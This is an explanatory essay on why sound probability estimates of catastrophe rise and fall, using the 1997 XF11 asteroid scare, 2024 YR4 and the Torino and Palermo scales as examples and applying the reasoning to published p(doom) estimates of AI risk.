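# How to communicate changing probability estimates of AI catastrophe

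## Why a sound probability estimate keeps changing

Many people now publish a probability that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for human extinction or an equally permanent and severe disempowerment. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the company heads Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic) and Elon Musk (xAI) have mentioned figures of about 10–25% in interviews. Panels of forecasters also publish estimates, and in September 2026 CBS News based a headline on one Anthropic researcher's opinion: *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

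All of these estimates are uncertain and will change with new evidence. Astronomers have faced the same difficulty since 1998. They publish the chance that a particular asteroid will hit Earth while they are still measuring its orbit, and then change it, sometimes within a day. So far, they have withdrawn every such warning that made headlines. *How astronomers rank dangerous asteroids (and what that means for you)* (Stahl, 2025) compares this to the boy who cried wolf. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because the boy was lying, whereas an astronomer who announces a 1% chance in January and zero in February may have been right both times. The reason is arithmetic, and it applies to other probability estimates too.

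### Belief, calibration and error

Gravity determines whether an asteroid will hit Earth on a given date, and chance plays no part. The impact probability that astronomers calculate for that date therefore describes what they know about the asteroid. Richard Binzel, the planetary scientist who devised the public scale for rating asteroid threats, says in Smithsonian Magazine's *The riskiest asteroid ever is no longer a threat* that the truth is zero or one, and "any number in between is just the space of your uncertainty." Philosophers call a probability in this sense a degree of belief.

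Even if a probability is only a belief, one can be better than another, partly because it is better calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if the events to which she gives 10% happen about one time in ten, and those to which she gives 70% about seven times in ten. *Extreme-Path Benchmarks for Sequential Probability Forecasts* (Pipping-Gamón and Wyner, 2026) states the condition for a forecast that changes over time: whenever the forecaster says 70%, the event follows in about 70% of all the situations that look the same to her at that moment. Calibration is a property of a long run of forecasts, so one outcome is weak evidence about it. For example, if an asteroid with a 1% impact probability misses, that does not show the estimate was wrong, because 99 in 100 such asteroids should miss.

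A probability estimate can change because new evidence arrives, which is a revision, or because it was wrong on the evidence already available, which is a correction. When the estimated chance of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth rose to about 3% in February 2025 and fell almost to zero within a week, both changes were revisions. The first famous asteroid scare, over 1997 XF11, included a correction. D'Abramo (2010) notes in *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements* that the original calculation was incorrect even on the data its author had at the time.

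Estimates of AI risk can also change without new evidence, when a forecaster corrects an earlier one. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) describes having published a 5% probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070. The same report gave a 65% probability that the advanced, agentic systems that might cause it would arrive by then. Together, the two figures implied that if such systems did arrive, Carlsmith would be about 92% confident that things would turn out well. On reflection, Carlsmith expected to be more frightened than that and, with no new evidence, concluded that 5% was too low.

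Revisions and corrections can both lead someone to publicly withdraw an earlier warning. The two look the same to outsiders, but only a correction is a reason to think that somebody made a mistake.

### A strip with Earth on it

Suppose astronomers have tracked a new asteroid for a few weeks. They can tell from its orbit that on a certain day some years ahead it will cross Earth's path somewhere along a strip 1,300,000 km long, and every part of the strip is equally likely given their data. Earth covers 13,000 km of the strip, so the chance of impact is 13,000 divided by 1,300,000, which is 1%.

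Further observations lengthen the observation arc, the span of time over which astronomers have measured the asteroid's position, and a longer arc gives a more exact orbit. Suppose the new measurements cut the strip to a third of its length. The asteroid was equally likely to be anywhere on the old strip, so each third is equally likely to be the one that remains, and Earth lies in only one of them. One time in three, Earth is still on the strip and covers 13,000 km of its roughly 433,000 km, so the chance of impact rises to 3%. The other two times, Earth is outside the strip and the chance falls to zero. A third of 3% plus two thirds of 0% is 1%, so the average is unchanged.

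In the 3% case, the asteroid's course has not changed. Astronomers have ruled out two thirds of its possible positions, all of which happened to be misses. During the 2024 YR4 episode, Richard Moissl of the European Space Agency (ESA) told reporters that better knowledge drives up the probability "even though nothing has truly changed," as CBS News reported. ESA (2025) likewise explained on its blog that Earth fills a larger fraction of the region of possible positions as that region shrinks.

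If 8,100 asteroids each start with a 1% chance of impact, we can cut every strip to a third again and again.

| Length of strip | Chance of impact if Earth is still inside | Asteroids with Earth still inside |
|---|---|---|
| 1,300,000 km | 1% | 8,100 |
| 433,000 km | 3% | 2,700 |
| 144,000 km | 9% | 900 |
| 48,000 km | 27% | 300 |
| 16,000 km | 81% | 100 |

Of the last hundred asteroids, 81 hit Earth. That is 1% of all 8,100, so the opening forecast was sound. Among the 8,019 that missed, the estimate at least tripled for 2,619, nearly a third, before it fell to zero. For 219 of them, it reached 27% or more.

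A third is still a minority, yet D'Abramo and ESA both describe a rise before the fall as the typical pattern, because real measurements arrive night by night and each trims the strip only a little. If one night's work removes a tenth of the strip, then nine times in ten Earth stays inside and the estimate rises from 1% to 1.1%, while one time in ten it drops to zero. The average is still 1%, but a small rise is now much more likely than a fall. An asteroid that is going to miss will therefore tend to show a run of small rises and then a collapse. An asteroid that is going to hit shows the same run without the collapse, and its estimate climbs to 100%, as ESA's *How asteroids go from threat to no sweat* (2022) explains. Nobody can tell early on which kind of asteroid they are watching.

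The strip simplifies what astronomers compute. Hirabayashi's *Calculating whether an asteroid might hit Earth* describes the region of possible positions as an ellipse. D'Abramo describes the full version, a blurred volume in the space of the six numbers that define an orbit. Monitoring systems draw sample orbits from this volume to estimate the chance that the true one ends in a collision. Because the edges are blurred, a real estimate usually falls steeply through small fractions of a percent instead of dropping straight to zero, but the averaging works the same way.

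### How far an estimate may move

What holds for the strip holds for a calibrated forecaster of any event: the expected future change in the estimate is zero. If a forecaster at 1% today expected to be, on average, at 2% next month, she would already have grounds for saying 2%. (Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.)

The rule is about the average change in an estimate, but people often misread it as a rule about direction. Carlsmith gives the example of a reader who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. That reader can be 99% confident that the estimate is about to rise. The likely rise is one point and the unlikely fall is 99 points, so the expected change is zero. Now suppose you think there is an 80% chance that the next generation of AI systems will be alarmingly capable, and you would put the chance of disaster at 50% if they are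 and 10% if they are not. Your estimate today should be 42%. There is an 80% chance that it will rise by 8 points and a 20% chance that it will fall by 32, so the expected change is again zero.

There is also a limit on how likely an estimate is to rise to a given level. If a calibrated forecaster now says p, the probability that she ever says a higher number q is at most p/q. From 1%, the chance of ever reaching 2% is at most one half, and the chance of ever reaching 10% is at most one tenth. Aldous (2013), in *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability*, uses a version of the following proof. Suppose you plan to buy a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, but only if the forecast reaches q, when a fair price is q dollars or slightly more. Because the bet is fair, you expect to spend as much as you collect. You expect to spend at least q times the chance that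 the forecast reaches q, and to collect at most p, the chance that the event happens. The chance of reaching q is therefore at most p/q. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) gives the general theorem, which dates from 1939 and is named after the mathematician Jean Ville. The asteroids in the table above meet the limit exactly, since 2,700 of the 8,100 reach 3% and 900 reach 9%.

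Aldous applied the same reasoning to the betting market for the 2012 Republican presidential nomination, a race in which commentators thought unusually many candidates surged and collapsed. If prices behave as calibrated probabilities, about five candidates should have reached 20% at some point, and five did. About three should have reached 33%, and three did. The match was looser at lower prices, with nine candidates reaching 16.6% against an expected six. The surges looked dramatic, but prices did not swing much more than calibrated probabilities would.

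Pipping-Gamón and Wyner calculate how high a sound forecast should peak when the event never happens. If the forecast starts at 1%, their formula gives a 32.7% chance that it peaks at 3% or more, which matches the 2,619 out of 8,019 asteroids found above. In a contest between two teams, neither a heavy favourite, the eventual loser should at some point reach a 90% chance of winning in about one game in nine. They compared this benchmark with the win probabilities that the broadcaster ESPN published for American football and basketball. The football figures fitted well. In basketball the losers' peaks were too high too often, which may mean that the model's probabilities move too much in response to events on court.

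If q is 100%, about ninety-nine of a hundred separate 1% warnings should end in withdrawal. The asteroid record fits this pattern. Stahl reports that between zero and six asteroids a year since 2002 have reached the lowest level of concern on the public scale, which covers chances up to 1%, and then dropped off it. But a long run of withdrawals does not make the next warning meaningless. If the hundred warnings are independent, the chance that at least one comes true is about 63%.

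D'Abramo doubts that the calculated probability is the right number to give the public. Dividing the rate at which asteroids of a given size hit Earth by the rate at which monitoring systems list new asteroids of that size as possible impactors gives the share of listed asteroids that will eventually hit. For asteroids about 300 metres across, that share is below one in a million, yet the monitoring systems had first given Apophis, an asteroid of that size, about one chance in 38. The ratio is a useful reminder that large asteroids seldom strike, but it pools every listed asteroid, whatever its calculated probability, so it cannot show that the few estimates of 1% or more are too high. There have been too few of those for anyone to check their calibration directly.

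Frequent small revisions to a forecast are not a sign of incompetence, though people do tend to revise too much. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, add up the squares of all the changes in a forecast. For a calibrated forecaster who starts at p and ends certain, this total must average p times (1 − p). For someone who starts at 50%, that average is 0.25, which is the total from either one jump to certainty or 2,500 steps of one percentage point. *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, a forum post, reaches the same 2,500 by a different method and concludes that an estimate should move by a point four or five times a week if the evidence about AI comes in evenly over ten years. The post adds that moves will probably be less frequent in practice because evidence comes in lumps. Augenblick and Rabin also examined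 more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found about 20% more movement than the forecasters' gain in certainty could justify.

Carlsmith mainly uses the p/q rule to check the estimates of AI sceptics. Anyone who says 1% today should think it less than 10% likely that they will ever say 10%. If they suspect that seeing a much more capable system would raise their estimate to 10%, and they think such a system is likely, their 1% is already too low. Likewise, a pessimist who is 99.99% certain of disaster should think it less than 1% likely that their estimate will ever fall to 99%.

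### p(doom)

A person's own estimate of AI risk is usually called p(doom), which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines as the subjective probability that AI will cause existentially catastrophic outcomes for humanity. The published values it lists range from 0% for the investor Marc Andreessen to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, with the computer scientist Yann LeCun under 0.01% and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%. Some of this spread is real disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety, and *The Economics of p(doom)* traces part of their disagreement to this uneven exposure.

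Some of the spread in estimates comes from the word "doom". *What is "p(doom)"?*, a page on a question-and-answer site about AI safety, points out that some people count only human extinction while others include dystopias that humanity survives. Some count only disasters before a date such as 2040, and some leave out catastrophes in which people misuse an AI that works as intended. Disempowerment is especially hard to classify. A commenter on the forum post *Low P(x-risk) as the bailey for low P(doom)* imagines a future in which humanity keeps the Solar System but loses the billions of galaxies it might otherwise have reached. Most people would hardly call that doom, yet it falls within the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk. Some forecasting panels avoid the word and ask about an "AI catastrophe", meaning an event caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the people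 alive.

The definition of catastrophe matters to anyone following a probability over time. A person who starts to count permanent disempowerment may raise their estimate from 5% to 20% without having learned anything or found a mistake. This change is neither a revision nor a correction, because the two numbers are probabilities of different outcomes.

Astronomers have four advantages that forecasters of AI catastrophe lack. First, they can measure an asteroid's orbit. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) uses new observations to predict that the asteroid will pass the Moon in December 2032 at 22,900 km, give or take 800, and gives the time to within about 50 seconds. No measurement of AI narrows the uncertainty in this way. Second, an asteroid forecast has a fixed date, after which everybody knows whether the asteroid hit, whereas a p(doom) with no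 time limit can never be shown to have been a false alarm. Third, astronomers have a record of past events, from which D'Abramo's formula estimates that asteroids of 100 metres or more hit roughly once every 3,000 years. Grey and Segerie note that AI forecasters have no such events to draw on and no standard method of calculation. Fourth, publishing a forecast doesn't change an asteroid's course unless somebody launches a mission to deflect it. A warning about AI may lead companies and governments to act, and so change the probability it announced. This is why the scientist Michael Nielsen objects to people in the industry treating p(doom) as settled regardless of their own choices. If such a warning prevents a catastrophe, the outcome alone cannot show whether the danger was ever there.

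## 1997 XF11: a warning withdrawn within a day

In March 1998 newspapers around the world reported that an asteroid a mile wide might hit Earth in 2028. A day later they reported that it would not, and most of them attributed the change to old photographs astronomers had just found. The photographs did change the forecast of how far away the asteroid would pass, but the warning of a collision was already wrong before anybody looked for them.

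Jim Scotti discovered the asteroid 1997 XF11 on 6 December 1997 with the Spacewatch telescope in Arizona. According to Time's *Asteroids*, he wrote to Brian Marsden that it stood out "like a sore thumb." Marsden directed the Minor Planet Center in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which collects the world's asteroid observations for the International Astronomical Union (IAU). Measurements by Japanese amateurs soon showed that the asteroid's orbit came very near Earth's, and Marsden added it as the 108th entry on a list of potentially hazardous asteroids.

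For the next two months, hardly anyone paid attention to the asteroid. The planetary scientist Clark Chapman, who wrote the fullest account of the affair (Chapman (1999), in *The Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*), blames a gap in responsibility. NASA officials assumed that Marsden could calculate impact probabilities, but his main expertise was in predicting where objects will appear in the sky. The specialists in close encounters worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), and nobody funded them to examine newly found asteroids. By February, Marsden calculated that the asteroid would pass about twice as far away as the Moon in October 2028. Then Peter Shelus of the University of Texas sent in new positions, which extended the span of observations to 88 days. Marsden's best estimate of the miss distance fell to 46,000 km (about 29,000 miles).

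### The announcement

On the afternoon of Wednesday 11 March, without consulting any outside scientist, Marsden published an IAU Circular, a bulletin that alerts observatories to objects that need watching. He wrote that the asteroid would pass 46,000 km from Earth on 26 October 2028, and that it was "virtually certain" to come within about 300,000 km, closer than the Moon. He did not mention a collision in the circular, but he knew that journalists read the circulars and had prepared a press sheet. In it he wrote that "the chance of an actual collision is small" but "not entirely out of the question." He also asked colleagues to search their archives for earlier images from specific years.

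Within half an hour, the press officer of the American Astronomical Society had e-mailed the sheet to science journalists. The New York Times was already writing its story from the circular. Its front-page headline the next day, quoted in *Asteroid Conundrum* (Ventura, 1998), was "Asteroid Is Expected to Make A Pass Close to Earth in 2028." Jack Hills, an astronomer at Los Alamos, calculated for the press that an impact would release 300,000 megatons and that an ocean strike would leave "only mudflats" where coastal cities had stood.

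Marsden had given no figure for the "small" chance, so other astronomers calculated one, Alan Harris of JPL within two hours. He estimated the chance of a hit by dividing the area of Earth's disc by the area of the wide circle around the predicted point through which the asteroid might pass, and got at least 1 in 1,000. That was about ten times the chance that any undiscovered asteroid of this size would hit Earth in the same thirty years. Binzel had recently proposed a five-point scale for such threats, the forerunner of the Torino Scale, and he rated 1997 XF11 at 3.5, higher than he had imagined any asteroid would score.

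### Zero within hours

At JPL, Don Yeomans and Paul Chodas were sceptical from the start. In 1992 Marsden had told reporters that Comet Swift-Tuttle had a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting Earth early in the twenty-second century. Yeomans showed that the estimate was wrong. He and Marsden argued in public, and relations between them had been cool since.

They asked Marsden for Shelus's measurements, because he usually held new data for a month before posting them. While they waited, they did the calculation with the older data, which went up to early February, and found that the chance of an impact in 2028 was effectively zero. Marsden sent Shelus's measurements after about two hours, and within fifteen minutes Chodas got the same result. Yeomans e-mailed colleagues "that's zero folks" that evening, five hours after the circular.

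Harris's calculation was wrong because it assumed that the region of possible positions was a circle. *Could Asteroid 1997 XF11 Collide with Earth?* (Chodas and Yeomans, 1998) explains that the region was more than 1,000 times longer than it was wide. A small error in an asteroid's speed along its orbit builds up every year, so after thirty years its position along the track is very uncertain, while sideways errors only swing back and forth. The result is a strip much like the one in the previous section, but this one passed about 28,000 km from Earth at its nearest point. Chodas thought the miss distance was four times more uncertain than Marsden did, and still found no chance of a collision.

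Two astronomers, one from JPL and one from MIT, asked Marsden that evening to publish a correction. Chapman (1998), in *The Asteroid Impact Scare of Mid-March 1998*, says that Marsden "explicitly refused" and was still telling reporters at noon on Thursday that the asteroid could hit. But Marsden's associate Daniel Green told the Washington Post's Kathy Sawyer that Marsden spent the day in television interviews and learned of the JPL result late, from reporters asking about a press release (Sawyer, in *Asteroid Far-Miss Moves Astronomers to Rethink System*). Chapman says he phoned Marsden at midday and begged him to compare notes with Yeomans, so it is hard to believe that Marsden knew nothing until the release.

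On Thursday Eleanor Helin's team at JPL reported finding the asteroid on films taken at Palomar Observatory in March 1990. These images extended the observation arc from 88 days to eight years. Both groups recalculated and agreed on a miss distance of about 600,000 miles (960,000 km), two and a half times the distance to the Moon. JPL noted in its press release, *Asteroid Will Miss Earth by "Comfortable Distance" in 2028* (1998), that Yeomans and Chodas had calculated an impact probability of zero before the images were found. Few newspapers reported this earlier result.

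### A correction and a revision on the same day

The estimated miss distance grew between Wednesday and Thursday because new evidence came in, so that change was a revision. It was a large one. By Marsden's account, a later analysis by the Finnish astronomer Karri Muinonen, based on the observations spanning 88 days, gave a chance of about 99% that the asteroid would pass closer than it actually will. The estimated chance of a collision also fell, but that change was a correction, because the warning had been wrong on the evidence available at the time.

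The case for calling the withdrawal a correction is strong. Muinonen, using a different method from JPL's, found that observations made by 22 December 1997 were enough to put the chance of a 2028 impact below 1 in 10⁴². In June 1998, ten specialists signed a joint summary, NASA's *1997XF11 and Its Possible Hazard to the Earth* (1998). They wrote that the miss distance had been uncertain by hundreds of thousands of kilometres, but every possible path missed Earth "by a substantial margin." They added that the Minor Planet Center had never calculated a probability, so its "small" chance was "largely subjective." Marsden conceded much of this in a new circular on 18 April, agreeing that by 23 December it had been evident that the asteroid could not hit in 2028, barring "highly unusual" effects.

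*Run for your lives! (Uh, never mind.)* (1998), an article from Columbia University by the science writer Tony Reichhardt, offers a little evidence on the other side. It says that before the photographs turned up, every team except JPL's agreed that the chance of impact was small but not zero. Chapman insists that every other expert already considered the asteroid safe. The figures fit both descriptions. On the day, Muinonen gave a maximum of between 4 and 20 in a million, which is not zero but at least fifty times lower than the 1 in 1,000 that Marsden's words implied. He took several more days to settle on essentially zero.

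Chapman also criticises JPL's "zero". Chodas's program had returned a number too small for the computer to hold, below 1 in 10³⁰⁰. That evening a fault in the plotting software had drawn the strip at right angles to its true direction, which confused him and Yeomans for a while. The fault did not affect the result, but another error easily might have. A researcher's chance of having made a mistake is far greater than 1 in 10³⁰⁰, and Chapman argues that a published probability should allow for it. He thinks it irresponsible to insist on any probability smaller than about 1 in a billion. He preferred the words of the NASA official Carl Pilcher, who told the press simply that the asteroid was "not going to hit."

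### Where "1 in 100,000" comes from

Marsden spent the summer of 1998 looking for ways the asteroid could have hit Earth after all, and he found possible impacts in 2037 and 2040.

He set out the argument that October in a talk to the British Astronomical Association, printed as *1997 XF11* (Marsden, 1999). Before 2028, the asteroid orbits the Sun every 1.73 years. A close pass in 2028 would change that period to between about 1.53 and 1.99 years, depending on the distance. If the new period were nine fifths of a year, the asteroid would complete five orbits in nine years and meet Earth again in October 2037. With a period of twelve sevenths of a year, it would return in 2040. Astronomers call the tiny stretches of the 2028 strip that lead to a later collision *keyholes*.

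To estimate the probability, Marsden noted that the orbits of Earth and the asteroid were drifting together and would cross around 2036. A collision would then require Earth to be at the crossing point when the asteroid came through. Earth is about 13,000 km wide and its orbit is about 940 million km long, so the chance is about 1.4 in 100,000 for each pass. The asteroid passes only once every year and a half or more, so the chance for the year is a little under 1 in 100,000. This is a rough estimate, and Marsden said a precise one would need millions of sample orbits. Chodas came to about the same figure in 1999.

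The figure therefore applies only to 2037 and 2040, and only to the evidence astronomers had before they found the 1990 images. The images ruled out collisions in those two years, so the probability for them really was revised, from about 1 in 100,000 to zero. But nobody knew of this danger on 11 March, and it cannot justify a warning about 2028.

To judge whether a 1 in 100,000 chance of impact was worth worrying about, Marsden compared it with the chance that an unknown 2-km asteroid would hit in any one year, and found the risk from 1997 XF11 perhaps a hundred times greater. Chapman compared it with the chance that an unknown asteroid larger than 1 km would hit at some time in the next fifty years, and found the risk from 1997 XF11 much smaller. That background risk is about 1 in 100,000 a year, or 1 in 2,000 over fifty years. Both comparisons are correct, and they differ mainly because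 they use different asteroid sizes and periods. At Marsden's rate for 2-km asteroids, the background risk over fifty years is about 1 in 200,000, so the risk from 1997 XF11 would be slightly above it if the asteroid is that large. In either case, 1997 XF11 made the next fifty years hardly any more dangerous.

### Did the publicity help?

Chapman argues that the announcement should never have gone out. Marsden could have shown his result to people with the right software, who needed fifteen minutes to refute it. There was no hurry, since the possible impact was thirty years off and the asteroid was bright enough to observe again in later years. He could have telephoned the few people likely to have old images, or asked for more observations of a "very interesting" asteroid without mentioning 2028.

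Marsden replied that a worrying asteroid had been neglected for three months and that his announcement ended the neglect. The Minor Planet Center had posted a table of where the asteroid would have appeared in 1990, and within a day Helin's team had found it there. "Surely, that is science working at its best," he said. Several observers supported him, and some argued that the attention would bring money for their searches.

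The timing supports Marsden on one point, since the archive search followed his request almost at once. But by his own account, the table on the web page led people to the images, and astronomers did not need a press sheet about collisions to use that table. The images were also not needed to answer the question that had frightened people. Marsden's complaint about neglect is stronger. Chapman lists this neglect among the two main failures, because nobody ran existing software on data that were already public for two and a half months. As a remedy, Marsden wanted more observations, while Chapman thought that money for better calculations would often do more good. Chapman was plainly right about 2028, but only more observations could have settled the matter for 2037 and 2040.

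Chapman was not a neutral judge, because he had commented for the New York Times on the 1992 comet scare, assuming Marsden's figures were right, and felt embarrassed afterwards. But his central claim rests on calculations by Chodas, Yeomans and Muinonen, and Marsden's April circular largely accepted their result.

### "Kiss your asteroid goodbye"

The press treated the withdrawal as a joke, a relief or a blunder. The New York Post ran the headline "Kiss Your Asteroid Goodbye!" and claimed in another that NASA needed a "crash" course in maths, although the mistake was not NASA's. Time printed "Whew!" and Newsweek "Never Mind." Time's website was harsher, giving its piece *Asteroid vs. Earth* the subheading "Doomsaying astronomer has egg on his face." On National Public Radio the commentator Daniel Schorr asked, "couldn't they have waited a few days before scaring us half to death?" Many reports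 described a dispute between NASA and the IAU, though both groups agreed on the new distance as soon as they had the 1990 data.

While others mocked the warning, Michael Ventura, a columnist at the Austin Chronicle, distrusted its withdrawal. He thought it suspicious that JPL had given a miss distance of 54,000 miles and then, within two hours, one of 600,000. He could not see why half a day of "frantic work" should outweigh Marsden's three months, and he suspected the authorities of calming people down to protect their own position. The observations had taken three months to collect, but JPL used them too, and the calculation takes minutes. A reader who knew only that the number had jumped could not tell that the first change came from a new calculation and the second from new photographs. Marsden gave Ventura further grounds for doubt by telling the New York Times, after the withdrawal,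 that the probability now seemed smaller "but it is not zero."

Binzel told The Christian Science Monitor (*Who Plays Paul Revere When a Comet Is Coming?*) that astronomers had lost too much credibility over the affair, and Chapman thought they had "surely" lost some of their reputation for reliable predictions. These are two insiders' impressions, and neither cites a survey. The anthropologist Benny Peiser, who ran an online forum on asteroid threats, thought the press had behaved rationally and that false alarms should happen in public, in effect "the more, the better." Public interest did not collapse. Chapman reports that asteroid impacts became the second most common subject of letters and messages to the head of NASA, after the supposed face on Mars.

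### Review before release

Within about a week, fifteen astronomers met in Houston and agreed to form a committee to calculate the risk from any threatening asteroid. US astronomers and NASA then proposed interim guidelines. Under these, anyone who found an asteroid apparently on course for Earth would tell only colleagues, who would try to confirm the orbit within 48 hours. NASA would then get 24 hours' notice before the public was told. Gareth Williams, Marsden's deputy, told the Monitor that observers abroad were "aghast" at an American institution trying to keep such news to itself. The Minor Planet Center also programmed its computers to hold back any suspicious new orbit until staff had obtained a second opinion.

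The IAU worked towards a version without the notice to NASA, and the Italian astronomer Andrea Milani tried the idea in 1999. He had calculated that asteroid 1999 AN10 had about a 1 in a billion chance of hitting Earth some decades after a close approach in 2027. He sent his paper to several colleagues and gave them two weeks to object. None objected to the calculation, and he then posted the paper on his website without announcing it. The quiet release aroused suspicion when Peiser came across the paper in April. He alleged a cover-up, and newspapers around the world ran the story.

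The IAU's revised *Position Statement* (2001) set out voluntary rules for any predicted impact at least as likely as the background risk, measured on the Palermo Scale, a technical scale for specialists. Before publishing anything, astronomers who predicted such an impact were to send their data and calculations in confidence to five reviewers: Chodas, Milani, Muinonen, Yeomans and Giovanni Valsecchi. The reviewers would normally reply within 72 hours, and the astronomers would then announce the prediction themselves, when and how they chose. The IAU would add a statement on its website only if the reviewers agreed that the risk was significant. If the reviewers disagreed with the astronomers or with each other, only the astronomers would be told. The IAU also said in advance that new observations would most likely bring the probability down to effectively zero. Marsden was to receive a copy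 of each prediction but was not a reviewer.

If Marsden had followed such a procedure in 1998, there would almost certainly have been no warning about 2028. But the procedure did not last long. In a 2006 symposium discussion printed with Engvold's *The IAU Role* (2007), Harris said that the review committee had "backfired" because it worked "essentially in secret." Valsecchi answered that checking a doubtful result is not secrecy, and that the committee had been necessary while only one group in the world was monitoring impacts. From 2002 there were two independent systems, one at JPL and one in Europe. Milani said that for the more serious cases the two teams compared results and posted them on the web within minutes of agreeing. Outsiders checked those pages every five minutes. He said astronomers still had to work out what to say in the short time between posting a possible impact and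 the press noticing it.

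## The Torino Scale: its design, its press and its rewording in 2005

Outside review could catch a wrong calculation, but it didn't help newspaper readers interpret a correct one. A reader told that an asteroid has one chance in 100,000 of hitting Earth in seventeen years still has to decide whether to care. Binzel wanted astronomers to make that judgement in advance and publish it as a single number.

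*Astronomers Revise Torino Scale Asteroid Advisory System* (Rayl, 2005) traces the idea to a dinner in Boston in 1992, where Binzel explained it to the astronomer Carl Sagan and to Louis Friedman, two founders of the Planetary Society, a group that campaigns for space exploration. Pressed by Friedman, Binzel described it in the society's magazine in 1995 and prepared a formal version for a United Nations conference on near-Earth objects. His colleagues discussed it but took it no further. The 1997 XF11 scare gave him a new argument for it, and in June 1999 he presented a new version at a workshop in Turin. The workshop adopted it under the city's Italian name, and the IAU endorsed it a month later.

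Binzel hoped people would come to use the scale as Californians use the Richter scale. He said in MIT News' *MIT researcher creates scale to assess Earth-asteroid close encounters* that a Californian told to expect a magnitude 1 earthquake tomorrow would say "So what?" but would react differently to a magnitude 6.

### Two quantities, one number

The Torino Scale runs from 0 to 10 in whole numbers and has five colours: white for 0, green for 1, yellow for 2 to 4, orange for 5 to 7 and red for 8 to 10. An asteroid's level depends on its impact probability and the energy it would release, which is half its mass times the square of its speed. Astronomers know the speed precisely from the orbit, but they usually have to infer the mass from brightness, and a faint asteroid may be small and pale or large and dark. Dark asteroids also tend to be less dense, so the errors in size and density partly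 cancel. In *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002) estimated that the mass is uncertain by a factor of about two in most cases.

The Torino Scale gives each level its own region on a chart of impact energy against probability. Any impact below one megaton (the energy of a million tons of TNT) rates 0 however likely it is, so asteroids less than about 20 metres across always rate 0. For asteroids just above that size, the line between 0 and 1 lies at one chance in 1,000, according to *2024 YR4* (2026), a paper on old images of that asteroid. The line drops as asteroids get larger. In *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* (2000), Binzel equated level 1 with a probability comparable to the background risk, which is the chance that some object of the same size will hit Earth in a given year.

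When its probability of collision reaches 1%, an asteroid moves up to level 3 if it could destroy a locality and to level 4 if it could devastate a region. Levels 5 to 7 cover more serious threats of regional or global catastrophe. Levels 8, 9 and 10 are for collisions that are more than 99% likely and would cause local, regional and global damage respectively.

The levels therefore do not rise step by step with the danger. An asteroid that could do only local damage has no level between 3 and 8, so it has the same rating at 2% as at 90%. A higher number is not always worse either, since a certain local disaster rates 8 while a possible global one rates 6 or 7. The Richter comparison fails here, because a larger Richter number always means a larger earthquake. It also fails because Californians learned what the Richter numbers mean from earthquakes they had felt, as Mulligan and Chapman point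 out in *Communicating about Cosmic Catastrophes*, and nobody has that kind of experience with asteroids.

The Torino Scale's whole numbers are easy to remember, but they can make small differences look large. In December 2024, three monitoring systems first estimated the probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth. Each got about 0.05%, and their figures were within 20% of one another. Borzych (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, reports that the two European systems nevertheless rated the asteroid 1 while NASA's rated it 0.

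Binzel also left the time remaining until the possible impact out of the scale. He recommended that astronomers always give the date with the number to convey the urgency. Chesley and colleagues objected that an impact in 90 days gets the same rating as one in 90 years, and that the scale gives no rating to impacts more than a century away. The asteroid 2004 VD17 reached level 2 in 2006 for a possible impact in 2102. Binzel had conceded in his paper that no single number could translate such a problem perfectly. In his defence, Mulligan and Chapman argue that even educated people rarely understand two-dimensional graphs, and that no other hazard scale expects the public to read one.

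### The Palermo Scale

By 2001, specialists were finding possible impacts so often that they needed to decide which asteroids deserved telescope time. The Torino Scale was little help because nearly all of these asteroids rated 0. Chesley and his four co-authors, all but one of them members of the IAU's review committee, proposed a second scale at a conference in Palermo. They wrote that they had not designed it for communicating with the public.

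The formula is

Palermo value = log₁₀ [ P ÷ (f × T) ], where f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8)

P is the impact probability, T is the number of years until the possible impact, and E is the impact energy in megatons. The background frequency f is the chance in any one year that some asteroid will strike with at least that much energy, so f times T is the background risk between now and the possible impact. The fraction divides P by this background risk, and the logarithm makes each factor of ten one step on the scale. A value of 0 means the known asteroid poses the same risk as the background, −2 means a hundredth of that risk, and +2 means a hundred times that risk.

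NASA's estimate of the probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth peaked at 3.1% on 18 February 2025. The possible impact was then about 7.8 years away and would have released about 7.8 megatons of energy.

1. The background frequency is 0.03 × 7.8^(−0.8), or 0.0058 a year, which is one such impact in about 170 years.
2. Over 7.8 years that makes a background risk of 0.045, or 4.5%.
3. Dividing 0.031 by 0.045 gives about 0.69.
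4. The base-10 logarithm of 0.69 is −0.16.

ESA's *Newsletter March 2025* (2025) gives the peak as −0.20. Most of the gap comes from the probability. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* records that ESA's own estimate reached only 2.8% that day. Putting 2.8% into the formula gives −0.21, and a slightly larger energy, 8.0 megatons instead of 7.8, would account for the rest. Even at that peak, the asteroid was only about two thirds as likely to hit Earth as some other asteroid of its size or larger was in the same eight years. ESA concluded that the case was "not so unusual."

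The formula also settles the argument over how the risk from 1997 XF11 compared with the background risk. Marsden and Chapman had used different sizes and different periods, and so reached opposite answers. The Palermo Scale sets both by counting every impact of at least the same energy between now and the date of the possible impact. Chesley and colleagues applied it to the later dates on which 1997 XF11 might have hit, using only the observations made before astronomers found the 1990 photographs. The combined value for those dates was −0.34, a little under half the background risk.

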